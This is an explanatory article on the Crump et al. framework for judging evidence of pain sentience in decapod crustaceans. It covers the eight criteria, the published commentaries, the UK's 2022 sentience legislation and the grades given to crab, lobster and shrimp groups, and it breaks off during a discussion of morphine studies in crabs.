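# The Crump et al. framework for assessing sentience in decapod crustaceans

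## What the framework is for and where it came from

The Crump et al. framework is a method for judging how strong the scientific evidence is that a given kind of animal can feel, and above all that it can feel pain. Crump, Browning and colleagues set it out in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (2022) and applied it to crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps. It has eight neural and behavioural criteria, a confidence level for each, and a rule of thumb for turning the results into an overall grade. The paper appeared in *Animal Sentience*, which publishes peer-reviewed target articles followed by short commentaries from other researchers, which only the editors review. Twenty-nine commentaries followed, and Crump, Browning and colleagues answered them in a joint Response in December 2022.

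Three of the five authors, Andrew Crump, Heather Browning and Jonathan Birch, were then at the London School of Economics (LSE). Crump is a biologist who specialises in invertebrate sentience. Browning is a philosopher who works on animal welfare and has been a zookeeper and an animal welfare officer. Birch leads the LSE's Foundations of Animal Sentience project, on which Crump and Browning worked. Alexandra Schnell, at Cambridge, compares learning and memory in distantly related animals, such as cuttlefish and crows. Charlotte Burn, at the Royal Veterinary College, studies animal behaviour and practical ways to improve welfare.

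### Pain and nociception

Sentience is the capacity to feel. In the broad sense, it includes sensory experiences, such as seeing and smelling, and feelings of warmth, hunger, boredom, pleasure and pain. A sentient animal need not be able to reflect on its feelings or understand those of others. Crump et al. focus on unpleasant feelings because pain, distress and harm matter most to welfare policy.

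A noxious stimulus is one that damages the body or threatens to. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of such stimuli, through receptors called nociceptors. Pain is a feeling, and either can occur without the other. In an article for the LSE, Crump explains how, using the example of a hand on a hot stove. Signals from the hand reach the spinal cord and then take two routes. One goes straight back to the arm muscles and pulls the hand away. The other goes up to the brain, where pain arises after the hand has started moving. The reflex would happen without pain, though an onlooker would take it as a sign of pain. A crab that snatches its leg from something hot has therefore shown only nociception.

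Researchers can ask people what they feel, and in other mammals they can look for brain mechanisms that share an evolutionary origin with the ones behind human pain. Invertebrates cannot report their feelings, and their brains differ so much from those of vertebrates that looking for shared mechanisms helps little. Crump and colleagues point out that crustaceans can see even though their eyes are very unlike mammalian eyes. This illustrates what philosophers call multiple realizability, the idea that different structures may do the same job. The analogy shows that having a different brain does not rule out feeling. But it gives no positive reason to think that crabs feel, because anyone can check that a crab sees by watching how it reacts to light, and nobody has a similar check for pain.

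Crump et al. therefore rely on behaviour and cognition, along with what biologists know about the animal's nervous system. They choose which behaviours to consider using hypotheses about what sentience is good for. One is that feeling lets an animal compare different needs, such as avoiding a burn and getting a meal, on a common scale and so put the most urgent first.

### The decapods

Decapods are an order of about 15,000 crustacean species, and researchers have studied very few of them with sentience in mind. Most of the work concerns true crabs (Brachyura), such as the shore crab and the blue crab. Other groups include anomuran crabs (Anomura), such as hermit crabs and the coconut crab, and spiny lobsters (Achelata). Astacid lobsters and crayfish (Astacidea) have claws and include the American lobster and the red swamp crayfish, a common laboratory animal.

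The word "shrimp" covers animals from both decapod suborders. Caridean shrimps (Caridea) belong to the same suborder as crabs and lobsters, while penaeid shrimps (Penaeidae) belong to the other. Penaeids are the shrimps farmers raise, and there is little research on them, so the evidence is weakest for some of the animals that people keep commercially.

### The lists the authors inherited

The framework is a revision of an older one. In 1991 a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics, in a report that researchers cite as Smith and Boyd, proposed seven criteria for the experience of pain:

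1. The animal has receptors for noxious stimuli in useful places on or in the body, with nerves running to the lower parts of a central nervous system.
2. It has higher brain centres that integrate information, especially a structure analogous to the human cerebral cortex.
3. Nervous pathways connect the nociceptive system to those higher centres.
4. Its central nervous system, especially the brain, has receptors for opioids, the family of substances to which morphine belongs.
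5. Painkillers change its response to stimuli that would hurt a human.
6. Its response works like a human's, in that the animal acts to avoid or limit damage to its body.
7. The response persists: the animal is unwilling to undergo the procedure again and can learn to associate harmless events with painful ones.

Crump and colleagues think this list is a good starting point but has two opposite faults. Its neural criteria are too narrow, because the working party had vertebrates in mind. Criterion 4 assumes that opioids are what dampens unpleasant experience, but many other neurotransmitters might do so, and an invertebrate could fail the test because its chemistry is different. Crump and colleagues think the relevant question is whether noxious stimuli lead *some* neurotransmitter system to alter the animal's decisions in the way one would expect if it were in pain.

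The behavioural criteria on the list are too easy to meet. Pulling a hand off a hot stove satisfies criterion 6 because it limits the damage, yet the reflex does not need pain. Criterion 7 has a subtler weakness. An animal can keep responding, and resist a second round, through sensitisation, which is a raised sensitivity to a stimulus it has met before. Jellyfish and sea anemones show sensitisation, though they have no central nervous system. Crump et al. hold that a criterion is badly motivated if animals like these can pass it. Their argument rests on the presumption that an animal without a central nervous system does not feel. Most readers will grant this, but it means that the criteria were based from the beginning on the view that sentience requires centralised processing.

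Crump et al. kept the first three criteria of the earlier framework but replaced references to "higher" and "lower" brain regions with regions that integrate information. They merged the opioid and painkiller criteria because painkillers normally work by mimicking the body's own compounds. They replaced the last two criteria with four stricter behavioural tests, for a total of eight criteria.

Crump and colleagues also drew on a second list, which Sneddon and colleagues published in 2014. It relies more on behaviour than the first, and Crump and colleagues thought it counted some things twice. For instance, it had separate entries for "Self-administration of analgesia" and "Pay cost to access analgesia". An animal that doses itself with a painkiller and an animal that gives something up to reach one are showing much the same thing, so Crump and colleagues made these two ways of meeting a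 single criterion. In any method that counts criteria, splitting one line of evidence in two inflates the score. Another entry, movement away from a noxious stimulus, can be a reflex that doesn't depend on feeling pain, like pulling a hand off a hot stove.

Crump and colleagues left physiological stress out of their framework because pain and stress can each occur without the other. Sneddon and colleagues had included it, and decapods would have scored well on that measure. Elwood and Adams reported in 2015 that shore crabs had higher blood levels of lactate, a marker of stress, after electric shocks. The difference remained when they compared only crabs that had behaved alike, so extra activity could not explain it.

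### Acting without certainty

Crump et al. acknowledge that no list of criteria could settle whether an animal is sentient, because any pattern of behaviour, cognition or neural activity might conceivably occur without feeling. They add the ethical premise that where the risks to welfare are severe, people must act on evidence that strongly supports sentience, even though it falls short of certainty.

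The premise bears on how much evidence is enough to justify protection, but it does not make it more probable that a crab feels pain. Someone who gave more weight to the costs for the fishing trade could accept every finding in the paper and still require more evidence. The case for requiring less evidence rests partly on the number of animals involved. Humans slaughter perhaps 500 billion crustaceans every year, according to the Royal Veterinary College's staff profile *Dr Andrew Crump*.

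Crump cites the treatment of human infants as a precedent. Into the 1980s, many surgeons rarely gave babies anaesthetics because they believed the screaming and writhing were only reflexes. Nobody has since proved that babies feel pain, but most people are now nearly certain that they do. The example shows that demanding proof before acting can cause harm. Pain is much easier to infer in babies than in lobsters, though, because babies have human nervous systems.

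### From a government commission to an Act

The framework began as work for the British government. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main statute against cruelty, covers only vertebrates. Seafish, the public body for the UK seafood industry, says in *Animal sentience and welfare* that the environment department (Defra) recognised concerns about species the Act does not cover. In 2020 the government asked the LSE team to assess the evidence for decapods and for cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Birch, Browning and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 scientific studies and also looked at how commercial practices affect the animals.

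They recommended that the law treat all cephalopods and all decapods as sentient, generalizing from the well-studied species to their relatives. Snopes' *Boiling Lobsters Alive May Eventually Be Illegal in the UK* (2021) reproduces their recommendations on slaughter. They said the government should ban boiling alive, slow heating, live dismemberment and immersion in fresh water wherever a more humane method is available, unless effective electrical stunning comes first. The methods they judged most reasonable were double spiking for crabs, splitting the whole body for lobsters, and electrocution with a specialist device.

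The animal sentience bill before Parliament originally defined "animal" to include only vertebrates. On 19 November 2021 the government announced that it would add decapods and cephalopods, and the bill became law with both included as the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The target article, which reprinted the review's summary of the decapod evidence, came out in 2022. The government had therefore decided before the 29 commentators responded, and the people who devised the criteria had also graded the evidence and recommended the change in the law. In *Animal sentience science and policy*, Crump (2022) defends this kind of involvement, arguing that researchers can inform policy without giving up scientific integrity. He also argues that the British Act, which had researchers' input, defines sentient animals far more plausibly than the American Animal Welfare Act of 1966, which did not.

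### What the Act has changed

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises decapods as sentient, requires policy-makers to give "due regard" to their welfare, and set up an Animal Sentience Committee to help Parliament hold ministers to account for doing so. It does not forbid cooks or fishermen to do anything, so it does less than the headlines of 2021 suggested. In *Decapods as food, companions and research animals*, one of the commentaries on the framework, Cooper, Tinarwo and Ventura (2022) set out what recognition should mean in practice: humane slaughter, a greater duty of care on owners of captive decapods, and protection for research animals. They noted that protecting research animals is awkward because learning more about decapods' capacity to suffer may require experiments that could make them suffer.

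Crump later concluded that there was "essentially no legal force" to stop someone causing a decapod extreme and unnecessary pain, which slightly overstates the gap. Older rules on killing already covered invertebrates, and in *Shellfish*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Zeichner (2024) pointed to a general duty of care that protects live decapods in transport. Anna Meredith and Penny Hawkins describe the rules on killing in the Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (2026). The regulations prohibit "avoidable pain, distress or suffering" and require whoever does the killing to have knowledge and skill, but the prohibition is hard to enforce because no guidance explains what counts as avoidable suffering in a decapod.

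In its *Animal welfare strategy for England*, released in December 2025, the UK government promised to publish guidance on lawful ways of killing decapods and to make clear that live boiling "is not an acceptable killing method". The headline of Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) overstates this, since the government promised guidance and did not issue a ruling. The same article cites a YouGov poll in which almost 80% of the British public said it is unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive *if* they feel pain in the process, and the framework addresses whether they do.

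Progress since then has been slow. In January 2026 the Shellfish Association of Great Britain accepted in its *Crustacean welfare statement* (2026) that the killing regulations seem to apply, but complained that nobody had yet explained what they require. When an MP asked when the guidance would be published, the Defra minister Angela Eagle replied on 31 March that it was "under development" (*Cephalopods and Shellfish*, 2026). By July campaigners were arguing that they did not need to wait for it. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) summarises a letter to the Welsh government from the Animal Law Foundation, a campaigning charity. The charity argues that a competent person can split a lobster in no more than ten seconds, while boiling can take several minutes, so the suffering is avoidable and boiling alive is already an offence under the Welsh killing regulations.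 The argument is strong, and it relies on the 2021 review for both the premise that the animal suffers and the list of better methods.

The industry's guidance on handling goes further than the law. The *Codes of Practice for the Welfare of Crabs, Lobsters, Crawfish and Nephrops* (2024) tell everyone in the trade to treat the animals "with care and respect" and encourage firms to put a senior manager in charge of compliance. Ministers have been more cautious. Eagle (2025) said in *Shellfish* that there were no plans to ban the sale of live decapods to the public. Eagle (2026) said in *Shellfish* that the government was gathering evidence and had not decided whether to bring decapods under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, and mentioned a forthcoming review of their welfare across the supply chain. In November 2026, the Animal Welfare Committee (2026), the advisory body responsible for that review,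 still listed it among projects to start later.

Decapods used in research are in much the same position. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects cephalopods but not decapods, so an experimenter needs no licence or ethical review to run a painful procedure on a crab. In *Regulation of decapods*, a Home Office letter of 6 March, Will Reynolds (2026) described a phased approach that starts with voluntary, industry-led standards, with legal protection possibly considered later.

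Meredith and Hawkins called the mismatch between the statutes scientifically unjustifiable and recommended that all of them adopt the 2022 definition. The government did not have to respond, because they had issued an opinion rather than a formal report. Crump was the first signatory of an open letter to Defra ministers on 26 November 2026, in which 126 academics and professionals supported the recommendation. Veit (2026) prints the text in *Breaking News*. The signatories want consistent protection for the animals that the Act already covers and a procedure for adding others. Ministers can extend the Act to more animals, but no standing process determines when the evidence for a new group, such as farmed insects, is strong enough to trigger a review.

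## The eight criteria and the objections to them

The first four criteria concern the animal's nervous system and the last four its behaviour. Crump and colleagues call none of the eight conclusive. A laboratory rat would satisfy all of them. As far as the authors know, jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly satisfy any, although a few studies report associative learning in anemones.

Human pain has a sensory side and an affective side. A person who cuts a finger perceives the injury and also finds the experience unpleasant. Birch and colleagues point out that people take painkillers such as morphine to control the unpleasantness, which is also the main reason pain matters ethically. Most objections to single criteria concern whether an animal could satisfy them just by detecting damage, without feeling anything unpleasant.

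### Criterion 1: nociception

The animal must have nociceptors, which are receptors that fire only when a stimulus is extreme enough to threaten tissue. Some respond to one kind of stimulus, such as pressure, heat or acid, and others to several. A receptor that responds to moderate warmth as well as scalding water is a thermoreceptor and does not count, so experimenters need to test a range of intensities.

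Having nociceptors is weak evidence that an animal feels pain, because noxious stimuli can be detected without a brain. Birch et al. describe a 2013 experiment in which severed octopus arms pulled back from pinches, fresh water and acetic acid, but not from gentle touch or seawater.

Jablonka and Ginsburg, in *Pain sentience criteria and their grading*, would drop the nociceptor criterion. Researchers want to know whether an animal's behaviour comes from nociception alone or from pain, and nociception is present either way. Six other commentaries make similar criticisms. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in their Response, *Animal sentience research*, answer that it makes sense to check for the basic equipment for pain before looking for anything subtler. They had already compared nociceptors to eyes, which slightly raise the probability that an animal has conscious vision. Both sides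 agree that nociceptors are weak evidence of pain. The disagreement matters mainly because the framework counts how many criteria an animal meets, so a weak criterion adds as much to the total as a strong one.

### Criteria 2 and 3: sensory integration and integrated nociception

To meet Criterion 2, an animal needs brain regions that can combine information from different senses. Consciousness researchers disagree about which regions sentience depends on in humans and other mammals, but they widely agree that those regions integrate information from many sources.

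The criterion does not name a particular structure. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues explain why this is sensible in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*. The view that sentience requires a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, used to be more common. It lost support as researchers found structures in other vertebrates, such as the pallium in birds, that arguably do the same job.

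Briffa, one of the commentators, doubts that integration needs a dedicated brain region, since a nerve net spread through the body might be enough. Crump et al. call this an intriguing direction and say they might widen the criterion if research linked decentralised processing to their behavioural criteria. That would be a problem for a criterion meant to supply separate evidence, because behaviour would then determine which nervous systems meet it.

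Criterion 3 requires neural pathways from the nociceptors to the integrative regions. If an animal had both but no connection between them, damage would set off only local reflexes, as in the severed octopus arm. Irvine (2022), in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, gives this criterion a lot of weight, partly because the same pathways may underlie many of the behaviours on the list. Fischer et al. note that unconscious people have nociceptors, integrative regions and the pathways between them, so all three can be present without feeling.

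### Criterion 4: analgesia

To meet this criterion, chemicals that affect the nervous system must change the animal's response to a noxious stimulus as they would if they eased pain or distress. These chemicals can be local anaesthetics, painkillers, anti-anxiety drugs, antidepressants or the animal's own neurotransmitters. If a substance that relieves human pain also makes an animal stop reacting to an injury, that is some reason to think the animal was in pain.

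A drug's effect must be specific to the noxious stimulus, so a drug that makes the animal generally sluggish does not count. Numbing the nociceptors counts for little, since it would have the same effect in an animal that felt nothing. Crump et al. give more weight to complex changes in behaviour and to drugs that act through integrative brain regions.

Irvine objects that almost any animal with nociceptors will meet this criterion. Animals that can detect damage always seem to have a system for damping the signals, and they may well respond to drugs that chemically resemble their own damping substances. Opiates alter the nociceptive responses of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with fewer than 400 neurons. Irvine sees two options. One is to accept that meeting the criterion is little evidence of pain. The other is to require that drugs alter the more sophisticated behaviours in Criteria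 5 to 7, but then the criterion adds little to the evidence those criteria already provide.

Comstock (2022), in *Pain in Pleocyemata, but not in Dendrobranchiata?*, worries that the drugs may be sedating the animals. One of his examples is eugenol, the active ingredient of clove oil, which people use for toothache. Whiteleg shrimp injected with eugenol stopped flicking their tails when pinched, but their heart rate and general activity also dropped, so they may have been too drowsy or paralysed to react. Experimenters can check for this by also giving the drug to uninjured animals. Crump et al. agree that a group cannot satisfy the criterion with high confidence unless researchers have controlled for sedation.

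They reply to Irvine that evidence "need not be conclusive to be relevant", and add that the best decapod studies found much more specific effects than a general slowing, such as anti-anxiety drugs acting on anxiety-like states in crayfish. This is a good defence of those studies, but it does not fix the criterion's wording, which requires only that an effect be "consistent with" relief from pain. The roundworm's response also meets that requirement.

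### Criterion 5: motivational trade-offs

In a motivational trade-off, an animal weighs something noxious or threatening against a possible reward when choosing what to do. The standard example is hermit crabs that tolerate more electric shock to keep a better shell. Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure is a common currency for decisions, which lets animals compare different needs on one scale. Later researchers extended the proposal to pain.

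A stimulus that only blocks a reflex to another stimulus does not count as a trade-off. Even sea anemones have reflexes that the presence of another anemone can inhibit. Crump et al. also cite evidence that a rat's spinal cord, disconnected from the brain, can make simple trade-offs. To meet the criterion, a trade-off must therefore be flexible enough to suggest central processing and a common measure of value. How much flexibility is enough is a matter of judgement, but Irvine considers this criterion the most clear-cut of the behavioural ones and thinks meeting it is strong evidence on its own.

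The philosopher Simon Brown doubts that pain is weighed against other needs in a common currency, even in humans. Pain may instead capture attention. A bad enough pain drives other needs out of mind, which would make genuine trade-offs harder.

Crump et al. reply that the hermit crab results fit either account. A higher voltage might give escape more weight in the crab's decision, or it might gradually reduce the crab's attention to everything except escape, with a better shell competing more strongly for the remaining attention. Both would involve central processing beyond a reflex.

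Under this reply, the experiments still count as evidence, but the reply is hard to reconcile with the criterion as written. If Brown is right, an animal could feel pain without a common measure of value. Schnell, Browning and colleagues nevertheless kept the requirement of an "evaluative common currency" in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, a later review by the same five authors.

### Criterion 6: flexible self-protection

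Tending, guarding, grooming or rubbing a wound counts as evidence of sentience if the animal probably has to represent where on its body the damage is. An animal that rubs the exact spot where acid touched it, and tries something else if that fails, provides stronger evidence than one that only jerks away.

"Flexible" here means that an animal's reaction to a given noxious stimulus can vary with the circumstances. Individuals may differ in what they do and in what order. A fixed reflex does not qualify, but the animal need not plan or reflect.

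Irvine finds the criterion hard to apply because it is unclear how much flexibility is enough, or how an observer could distinguish a locally wired protective reflex from behaviour that uses a central map of the body. Fischer et al. report the related difficulty that decerebrate rats, whose upper brain has been removed or disconnected, still show flexible self-protection, though most researchers assume they feel nothing.

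Schnell et al. accept that the wording leaves open which kinds of self-protection involve representing a location. They present this as deliberate, since they want the criteria to prompt scientific debate rather than replace expert judgement. As a result, two careful reviewers could watch the same crab rub its claw and disagree about whether the behaviour meets the criterion.

### Criterion 7: associative learning

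In classical conditioning, an animal learns to associate one stimulus with another, such as a light with a shock. In instrumental, or operant, conditioning, it learns the consequences of its own actions, for instance that pressing a lever stops the shock. As first published, the criterion accepted either kind so long as the learning involved noxious stimuli. Feelings might help with this learning by marking a light or an action as good or bad, so that the animal does better in similar situations later. Sensitisation does not count, and neither does habituation, in which an animal gradually stops responding to a repeated stimulus.

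Simple classical conditioning can probably occur unconsciously in people. Crump et al. acknowledged this in the target article but included classical conditioning because researchers still disagree about which kinds of learning involve consciousness, and Crump et al. did not want to miss relevant evidence. Four commentaries objected to its inclusion. Mallatt and Feinberg (2022), in *Decapod sentience*, called this a minor problem in a promising framework and regarded complex learning, such as operant learning, as the more valid marker.

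The objections persuaded the authors to offer an amendment in the Response. Under the new wording, the learning must go beyond classical conditioning in which a single stimulus overlaps in time with the noxious one. It is no longer enough for an animal to learn about a light that is still on when the shock arrives. A note adds that three kinds of learning provide stronger evidence than others:

- **Instrumental learning**, in which the animal learns from the results of its own actions.
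- **Reversal learning**, in which the experimenter swaps the rule. If the left side of a tank used to be dangerous and the right side safe, the animal must now learn the opposite.
- **Trace conditioning**, in which there is a gap between the two stimuli. The light goes off before the shock arrives, so the animal has to connect the shock with something that is no longer there.

Forms of learning such as trace conditioning and instrumental learning count for more because experiments have linked them, at least tentatively, to consciousness in humans. Some studies suggest that people must be aware of the stimuli to acquire trace conditioning. For instrumental learning, a 2007 study by Pessiglione and colleagues seemed to show that people could learn from stimuli they did not consciously notice, but Skora and colleagues found in 2021 that they could not. Crump et al. take this change in the evidence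 as a reason for having kept instrumental learning on the list. It is also a reason for caution, since another reversal would weaken the criterion again.

Crump et al. asked readers whether the amendment was an improvement and said it would not materially change their assessment of decapods, for which there is strong evidence of operant conditioning. Schnell et al. have since adopted the amendment and renamed the criterion "sophisticated associative learning". Fischer et al. would instead give some credit for simple learning and more for complex learning.

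Crump et al. declined to make the criterion even stricter by requiring "unlimited associative learning", which Jablonka and Ginsburg's theory ties to consciousness. This is an open-ended ability to learn about new combinations of stimuli and actions and to build on what one has learned. Very few experiments have tested for the full ability, so almost every animal would lack evidence of meeting the stricter criterion.

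Woodruff (2022), in *Sentience in decapods*, objected that once scientists understand the neural mechanism behind a piece of learning, they may no longer need sentience to explain it. Crump et al. reply that this depends on the mechanism. One that involved only the peripheral nervous system would count against a role for feeling, while one analogous to the brain structures that may underlie human sentience would support it. They also point out that neuroscientists are starting to understand the circuits behind some human emotions, yet people still feel them.

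### Criterion 8: analgesia preference

An injured animal can meet this criterion by learning to give itself a painkiller or anaesthetic, learning to prefer a place where it can get one, or choosing the drug over something else it needs, such as food. The injury matters because an uninjured animal that seeks out a drug might simply like the effects.

Researchers can test whether an animal prefers a place by using conditioned place preference, which is common in pain research on mice and rats. The animal experiences injury or relief in one of two chambers, and the experimenter later sees which chamber it chooses. Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* describes how Robyn Crook used this method on pygmy octopuses at San Francisco State University. Crook placed an octopus between a chamber with striped walls and one with spotted walls, and found that the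 octopuses behaved as mammals do.

Crump et al. describe only Criterion 8 as compelling evidence in its own right. Irvine thinks it adds little. Learning to take a drug or go to its location is associative learning, which Criterion 7 already covers. Choosing the drug over food is a trade-off, as in Criterion 5, but Criterion 8 does not require the trade-off to be flexible, so an animal with only nociception might make it.

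Edgar Walters, who studies responses to injury in molluscs and mammals, is much closer to Crump et al. on this. He argues that most proposed criteria have no necessary link to the affective side of pain. He thinks the best evidence is voluntary behaviour showing that an animal has learned both to avoid things it associates with a noxious experience and to prefer places it associates with relief. In 2022 he concluded that, by this standard, the octopus was the only invertebrate for which there was good evidence.

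Irvine is right that tests of relief rely on learning, but in these tests the animal learns what ends a state that has continued since the injury, whereas in an ordinary avoidance experiment it learns what predicts a shock. An unpleasant state that the animal wants to end is close to what people mean by suffering. Even this evidence is not proof, because an animal without feelings might still learn to seek out whatever reduces activity in its nociceptors.

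### What the authors left out

Robert Elwood, who has done much of the experimental work on pain in crabs, regretted that the criteria excluded physiological stress. Elwood (2022), in *Pros and cons of a framework for evaluating potential pain in decapods*, also worried that researchers would be less willing to try new methods that did not match any of the eight criteria. Crump et al. still considered physiological stress poor evidence of sentience, though it may reveal something about the causes of pain in animals that people already regard as sentient. It can also help in testing other criteria, as when experimenters stress a crayfish to see whether an anti-anxiety drug calms it. In response to the worry about new methods, they said they would amend the list as researchers developed better indicators.

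Elwood also wanted to include behaviour that occurs only some time after a noxious stimulus has stopped, since such behaviour cannot be part of a reflex. Crump et al. replied that his wording would cover moving, sleeping, courting and fighting. This criticism is fair, but a narrower wording might avoid the problem. Avoiding a place long after being hurt there is a delayed response, and it already counts as learning under the framework.

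Other commentators proposed criteria that nobody had yet tested in invertebrates. Veit (2022), in *Integrating evolution into the study of animal sentience*, suggested life-history complexity, which is roughly how many competing demands an animal has to balance over its life. A generalist such as the brushtail possum would score higher than a koala. Veit reasoned that sentience may have evolved to handle trade-offs, so animals that face more of them have more use for it. He also considered the criterion practical, because biologists know far more about the life histories of little-studied animals than about their responses to pain. Crump et al. objected that it is very unclear how anyone would count the demands. The measure would also show at most that sentience would be useful to an animal, and animals do not evolve every useful trait.

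Key and Brown (a different Brown) proposed looking for "observer networks", roughly circuits that monitor what other circuits in the brain are doing. Butlin proposed comparing conscious and unconscious processing in the same animal. For example, if trace conditioning needs consciousness, it should disappear when an experimenter masks the stimuli or distracts the animal. Crump et al. agreed that such a result would be compelling, but replied that both proposals are plans for future research, while the framework is for assessing existing evidence. Relying on existing evidence makes sense for a tool that governments need now, but it also means that the list of criteria reflects what researchers happen to have studied.

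Research has mostly concerned pain, and several commentators, including Kristin Andrews, Frans de Waal, Mark Solms and Souza Valente, criticised the framework for concentrating on it. Solms offered criteria for sentience in general. Crump et al. thought that some of these, such as being alive and having several survival needs, were too easy to meet, and that others resembled their own behavioural criteria. Woodruff thought that four of the existing eight criteria could already serve for sentience in general: sensory integration, trade-offs, self-protection and associative learning. Gibbons and Chittka instead wanted the list narrowed to pain alone, because they feared that a broader list could miss evidence that matters for animals undergoing invasive procedures.

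Crump et al. gave legal and practical reasons, as well as ethical ones, for focusing on pain. Ministers can extend the Animal Welfare Act 2006 to invertebrates only on evidence that the animals can experience "pain or suffering". There is also more research on pain than on any other feeling. Crump et al. did not mean to imply that every sentient animal feels pain. However, an animal that felt hunger or boredom but not pain could do badly on their criteria.

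Preventing pain may not be enough to ensure the welfare of animals that feel it. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, a later article in the same journal, proposes using the criteria to establish that an animal's welfare is at stake. It then proposes using a separate scheme, which describes conscious experience in five dimensions, to work out what else captivity might deprive the animal of.

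## How evidence becomes a grade: crabs, lobsters and shrimps

Crump and colleagues grade a group of animals by rating, for each criterion, how confident they are that the group satisfies or fails it. The rating depends on the amount and quality of the evidence.

- **Very high**: the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt.
- **High**: the authors are convinced, though some reasonable doubt remains.
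- **Medium**: worries about the quality or reliability of the evidence rule out high confidence.
- **Low**: there is little evidence either way.
- **Very low**: the evidence is seriously inadequate.
- **None**: there is no evidence.

They then count the criteria that the group satisfies with high or very high confidence. A medium rating adds nothing to the count.

| Criteria satisfied | Evidence of sentience | What the authors recommend |
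|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong | Protect the animals; no urgent need for more research |
| 5–6 | Strong | Treat the animals as sentient in welfare law |
| 3–4 | Substantial | Legal protection may be reasonable, for example if better-studied relatives have a stronger case |
| 2 | Some | Do not rule sentience out |
| 0–1 | Unknown or unlikely | Unknown if research is missing; unlikely if good studies show the other criteria to be absent |

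The authors call this scheme a rule of thumb and expect people to look at the whole body of evidence when they use it.

### The decapod results

The table below gives the ratings for six groups of decapods (VH = very high, H = high, M = medium, L = low, VL = very low). The last two columns show the results of the counting rule.

| Group | 1 Nociception | 2 Sensory integration | 3 Integrated nociception | 4 Analgesia | 5 Trade-offs | 6 Self-protection | 7 Learning | 8 Analgesia preference | Count | Grade |
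|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True crabs | H | VH | L | VH | L | VH | H | VL | 5 | Strong |
| Anomuran crabs | H | VH | L | L | M | H | L | VL | 3 | Substantial |
| Astacid lobsters and crayfish | H | VH | L | VH | L | L | M | VL | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | H | VH | L | L | L | L | M | VL | 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | H | VH | L | M | L | M | L | VL | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps | H | L | L | M | L | L | L | VL | 1 | Unknown or unlikely |

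The paper's conclusion describes the evidence for caridean shrimps as "substantial", but they meet only two criteria in the table, which amounts to "some evidence". The abstract uses "substantial" only for anomurans and astacids, so the word is probably a mistake in the conclusion.

Every decapod group has a low rating on Criterion 3 and a very low one on Criterion 8, so none could have scored more than six, which is too low for the top grade.

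### Nociceptors and the brain

All six groups received a high rating for nociceptors, although nobody had conclusively found a nociceptor in a decapod. Puri and Faulkes had recorded nerve activity in the severed antennae of red swamp crayfish. Acid and alkali produced no consistent response. Water at 60 °C did, but they had not tested milder temperatures, so the receptors might also respond to ordinary warmth.

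The case for a high rating was therefore indirect. Insects, close relatives of crustaceans, have nociceptors. Two species of lobster, a crayfish and a crab produce TRPA ion channels, a family of proteins that detect harmful stimuli in many animals. One of these channels resembles a fruit fly protein called "painless", and flies without that protein no longer avoid noxious heat, pressure or chemicals. Crump and colleagues also reported that decapods have TRPV1, a channel involved in mammalian nociception. Walters pointed out that this was wrong, and Crump and colleagues clarified in their Response that decapods have other channels from the TRPV subfamily, but not TRPV1. The correction removes one piece of evidence but does not affect the TRPA findings.

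If this rating were medium, every group except the penaeids, which already have the lowest grade, would drop one grade. Comstock thinks the rating is too high for penaeids in particular, since none of the studies cited found nociceptors in them.

More direct evidence has since appeared for true crabs. Kasiouras, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean*, recorded from the nervous systems of 20 living shore crabs. They immobilised each crab, cut a small window in its shell and put electrodes in the brain or in the nerve tissue that links the brain to the rest of the body. They applied acetic acid to the eyes, antennae, legs and claws, or pressed on them with fine filaments. Acid produced activity from every area, and this activity lasted longer than the response to pressure. Mussel juice produced no response, which suggests that the crabs' nervous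 systems were not reacting to just any chemical.

The electrodes picked up many nerve cells at once, so the experiment did not isolate individual nociceptors. Some areas responded to a pressure of 0.008 grams, far below the 0.1 grams that nociceptors in fish need, and Kasiouras and colleagues could not rule out an ordinary response to touch. The acid results are better evidence for Criterion 1. They also bear on Criterion 3, because the signals reached the central nervous system. Crump and colleagues had rated that criterion low because nobody had traced a pathway from nociceptors to the integrative regions. The new recordings make such a pathway more plausible but do not trace it.

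The evidence on the integrative regions themselves is much better. In crabs, the main candidates are the paired hemiellipsoid bodies. In a 2016 experiment, Maza and colleagues repeatedly showed crabs a threatening visual stimulus until they stopped trying to escape. When the background changed, both the crabs and their hemiellipsoid bodies reacted again. Lobsters and crayfish have smaller hemiellipsoid bodies but large accessory lobes, which also combine information from several senses. Five groups therefore have a very high rating, though penaeids have a low one.

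### Painkillers and anti-anxiety drugs

The best drug evidence comes from a 2014 study of crayfish by Fossat and colleagues. They put crayfish in a maze with light and dark arms. Crayfish that had been exposed to repeated electric fields spent less time in the light and had more serotonin in their brains. Injecting serotonin into unstressed crayfish made them avoid the light too. Chlordiazepoxide, a drug used to treat anxiety in humans, made the stressed crayfish explore the light arms again. Later experiments found the same pattern when the stress came from aggressive crayfish instead of electricity.

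This is good evidence for Criterion 4, but Crump and colleagues did not count it towards Criterion 5. Stress might simply make a crayfish more sensitive to threats, without the animal weighing anything up. Hunger can change a roundworm's tolerance of threats through a single type of nerve cell.

The results for morphine in crabs conflict. Héctor Maldonado's laboratory found that morphine reduced the defensive response of the crab *Neohelice granulata* to electric shocks, and that larger doses reduced it more. Naloxone, which blocks opioids, cancelled this effect. Morphine did not affect eye movements unrelated to danger, which counts against general sedation. But when Barr and Elwood tested shore crabs in 2011, morphine made them less likely to enter a dark shelter where they might get a shock. If morphine had eased pain, they should have been more likely to enter. The crabs given morphine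 were limp and could not move their limbs normally.

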